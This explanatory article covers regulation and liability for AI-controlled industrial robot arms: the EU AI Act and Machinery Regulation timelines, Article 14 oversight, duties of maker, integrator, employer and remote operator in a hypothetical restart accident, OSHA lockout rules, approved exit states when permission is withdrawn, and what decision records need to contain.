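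The high-risk rules can therefore cover the network that stops the arm but not the one that moves it. This makes sense if the certified stop works whatever the policy does. The distinction is less convincing for harm that stopping can't prevent, as when the policy lets go of a housing above someone's foot.

The timetable changed in July 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the changes were published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

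| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | the Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | the AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses, such as software that monitors and evaluates workers |
| 2 August 2028 | the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products, and by the same day the equivalent rules for machinery |

Software that scores remote operators and assigns them robots based on the operators' behaviour may be high-risk, even if the robots' own AI isn't. The December 2027 date can therefore matter in a robot control room.

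### What Article 14 requires, and how it reaches robots

Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. For a robot, halting in a safe state takes more than freezing the software, because the arm may be holding a housing over somebody.

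The Omnibus left this article unchanged but moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14, and the Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

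industriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing unions, objects that high-risk machines will no longer fall automatically under the strictest AI obligations. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* sees a regulatory gap until the new requirements arrive. On the other side, the European Parliament describes the change as removing overlaps while keeping an equivalent level of health and safety. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full in the meantime.

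The delay is shorter than the unions' objection suggests, because the AI Act's rules for other products don't start until August 2028 either. A more lasting gap is that the Commission doesn't have to carry Article 26 of the AI Act over to the rules for machinery. That article requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The new rules may therefore require a maker to build a good console without requiring the employer to assign someone with real authority to use it.

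### Who owes what in the restart accident

| Party | Main duty before the accident | Question after it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the arm | a safe arm, with instructions for building it into a cell | Did the instructions cover remote restarts? |
| Integrator | risk assessment and conformity of the finished cell | Why could the arm start with a person inside? |
| Employer | safe working procedures, training and staffing | Who allowed remote resets, and on what assessment? |
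| Remote worker | reasonable care, in line with training and instructions | Did the worker have any sign that someone was inside? |
| Software supplier | a console and policy without dangerous defects | Did "clear" on the screen mean the cell or only the curtain? |

An arm without a gripper can't do a specific job, so the European Union classes it as partly completed machinery. Its maker supplies a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions. The integrator who turns it into a working cell is the manufacturer of the finished machine and must assess its risks, declare its conformity and affix the CE mark. An employer who builds a cell for its own use has the same duties.

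An employer can also become a manufacturer later by making a "substantial modification". This is a change that the maker didn't plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires either new safeguards that involve changing the safety control system or new measures for stability or strength. Suppose the employer added the remote console a year after buying the cell. If restarting from a distance is safe only with an extra scanner connected to the safety controller, the employer has probably made a substantial modification and needs a new conformity assessment. Retraining the policy usually won't count unless the new version needs extra safeguards, for example because it moves faster.

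The regulation gives few duties to a company that supplies only the policy. It counts software as a safety component if the software performs a safety function and its supplier sells it separately. That would cover a failure monitor sold to protect people, but not an ordinary policy. Civil liability reaches further, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

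The EU's framework directive on safety at work, 89/391/EEC, sets out the employer's general duties. Workers must take care of their own safety and that of others as far as their training and instructions allow, but the employer remains responsible. This is also true if the remote worker works for an outside firm that the employer has hired.

In the example, whoever designed the restart is mainly at fault. That is the integrator or, if the console was added later, the employer. The remote worker followed the procedure and could not have known that the technician was inside. The answer would change if the technician had phoned the control room first, or if the remote worker had ignored an alarm. Courts decide such cases under national law and may divide liability among several parties.

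### How US rules differ

The technical requirements in the United States are much the same, because the voluntary national standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, has no specific standard for robots and relies on general rules about machine guards and energy control. It can also use the "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. An inspector can cite R15.06 as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard.

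OSHA's lockout rule would matter most in the example. During servicing, each worker puts a personal lock on the machine's energy supply, and normally only that worker may remove it. The person in danger controls the restart, and no remote console can override the lock. The rule exempts minor, routine adjustments during production if other measures protect the worker effectively. A curtain that loses track of the person does not do this well, so an employer would struggle to justify using the exemption for straightening a housing.

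OSHA's rules bind employers, not robot makers. Workers' compensation usually prevents injured employees from suing their employer, so the technician would be more likely to sue the maker, the integrator or the software supplier.

### When somebody withdraws permission midway

In the restart accident, the remote worker gave the arm permission to move when nobody should have. Permission can also end while the arm is moving. A supervisor may cancel an order, an operator's authority may expire with the shift, or engineers may withdraw a policy version while the arm is lowering a housing.

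Physical actions aren't atomic, which means they can stop partway and leave things changed. For example, an arm that stops halfway through placing a housing leaves it hanging above the fixture. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams need to define approved exit states for these cases.

A robot can lose permission to act even when it has no fault and poses no hazard. For example, an arm that carries a housing to the bench for a cancelled order is working properly and endangering nobody, but it is no longer authorised to do that task.

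| | Fault | Hazard | Withdrawn permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has changed | part of the robot no longer works properly | someone could get hurt | nobody authorises the action any longer |
| Time available | often none | until the robot could reach the person | usually enough for a controlled exit |
| End state | whatever the working parts can hold | at rest before contact | the exit approved for that phase of the action |
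| Who may restart | someone who has found and repaired the fault | someone who has checked the space | someone with authority over the task |

For the housing, the exit might be to back away if the gripper hasn't closed, set the housing down on the nearest support if the arm is carrying it, or finish the last few millimetres if the housing is already entering the fixture. A protective or emergency stop has to override all of these. The console also needs separate buttons for "cancel" and "stop". Otherwise, someone who sees a colleague in danger could cancel the job and the arm would keep moving.

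Existing automation may already define some exits. Gill-Lakhowal mentions two standards, PackML for the operating states of packaging machines and ISA-88 for batch processes, and also the positions that devices take when they fail. Teams should check how much of the robot's work these cover.

A learned policy makes this harder because its actions have no marked phases. The software would have to infer the phase from measurements such as gripper force and the height of the load. A tested fallback controller should perform the exit instead of the policy, since the policy may be what lost permission.

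Gill-Lakhowal proposes testing the system by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit. Random timing can catch moments the designers forgot, but it can miss short phases. If pressing the housing into the fixture takes half a second of a 20-second cycle, each test has a 2.5% chance of falling in that phase. A hundred tests would have about an 8% chance of missing it, and a team would need 119 tests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. It is better to choose random moments within each phase and add tests at the transitions.

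Gill-Lakhowal also wants teams to record how long the motors take to respond when permission is withdrawn, who approved the exit movement, and who had authority over the arm at each stage. The approval matters because the arm keeps moving after its permission has ended, so someone must have accepted that movement beforehand.

### Responsibility without control

A name in a log doesn't prove that the person could have prevented anything. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in a moral crumple zone the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, blame fell heavily on the operators, although misleading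 instruments or a sudden return of control from the automation had made their task much harder.

The remote worker's console could easily produce the same result. Suppose it displays "Confirm that the cell is empty" before each restart, and the worker handles 150 harmless stops per shift with a target of 30 seconds each. The click records that a person checked the cell, but the camera doesn't show all of it. If someone is inside and out of view at one stop in 5,000, the worker will encounter this about once in 33 shifts and won't be able to see the person on the screen, however carefully they look.

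A person can have real authority over stopping and restarting a robot if they have enough time, the necessary information and a stop that works. In lockout, for example, the technician knows who is inside and the lock physically prevents a start. A remote worker could have similar authority if cameras covered the whole cell, the arm could stay stopped indefinitely, and there was no penalty for refusing a restart. It would then be fair to blame that worker for restarting the arm without looking. Removing the person from the decision wouldn't necessarily be safer, because when the sensors can't establish that the cell is empty, somebody has to decide whether to restart.

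A robot's operator and the company that deploys it can share responsibility for an accident. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had real control through a working brake, but had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. US investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber, which had made one person's unbroken attention a main safeguard, for inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers.

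The power to refuse is the easiest condition to overlook. In the Figure AI dispute, the former head of product safety says he could object to decisions but not block them. A remote worker who needs a manager's approval to keep a robot arm stopped is in a similar position.

### What the record has to contain

To tell real authority from nominal authority, investigators need to know what the person could see and do at the time. For the restart, the record should contain:

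- the name, employer and role of the person in control, and how many other robots that person was supervising
- the images, alarms and messages on the screen, as the person saw them, including any part of the cell that no camera covered
- the times of the stop, the request, the restart command and the first movement
- the state of the scanner and other protective devices, and the date of the last test of the remote stop
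- the choices the console offered, such as refusing or calling someone on the floor
- the person's training, time targets and earlier refusals, and what happened after those refusals
- the versions of the policy, console and safety software
- the name of whoever approved the restart procedure, and the risk assessment behind it

The times alone can show a lot about who is responsible. If the restart command came 1.5 seconds after the image appeared, the worker hardly looked at it. If that was normal for every operator on the shift, the employer knew or should have known that the check was a formality. If no operator refused any of thousands of restarts, that would suggest the same thing, unless the sensors had already excluded every case worth refusing.

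Such a record also lets the employer monitor operators closely. The employer should limit who can see it and keep it out of routine performance reviews. Otherwise, operators may start acting to look good in the log, for example by waiting ten seconds before each click without looking.

The legal minimum of one year for keeping safety-decision data is too short for this purpose. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim, from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was liable. An employer or maker who deletes the data after one year may be unable to show that the restart was reasonable, and the remote worker may lose the only evidence that the technician never appeared on the screen.
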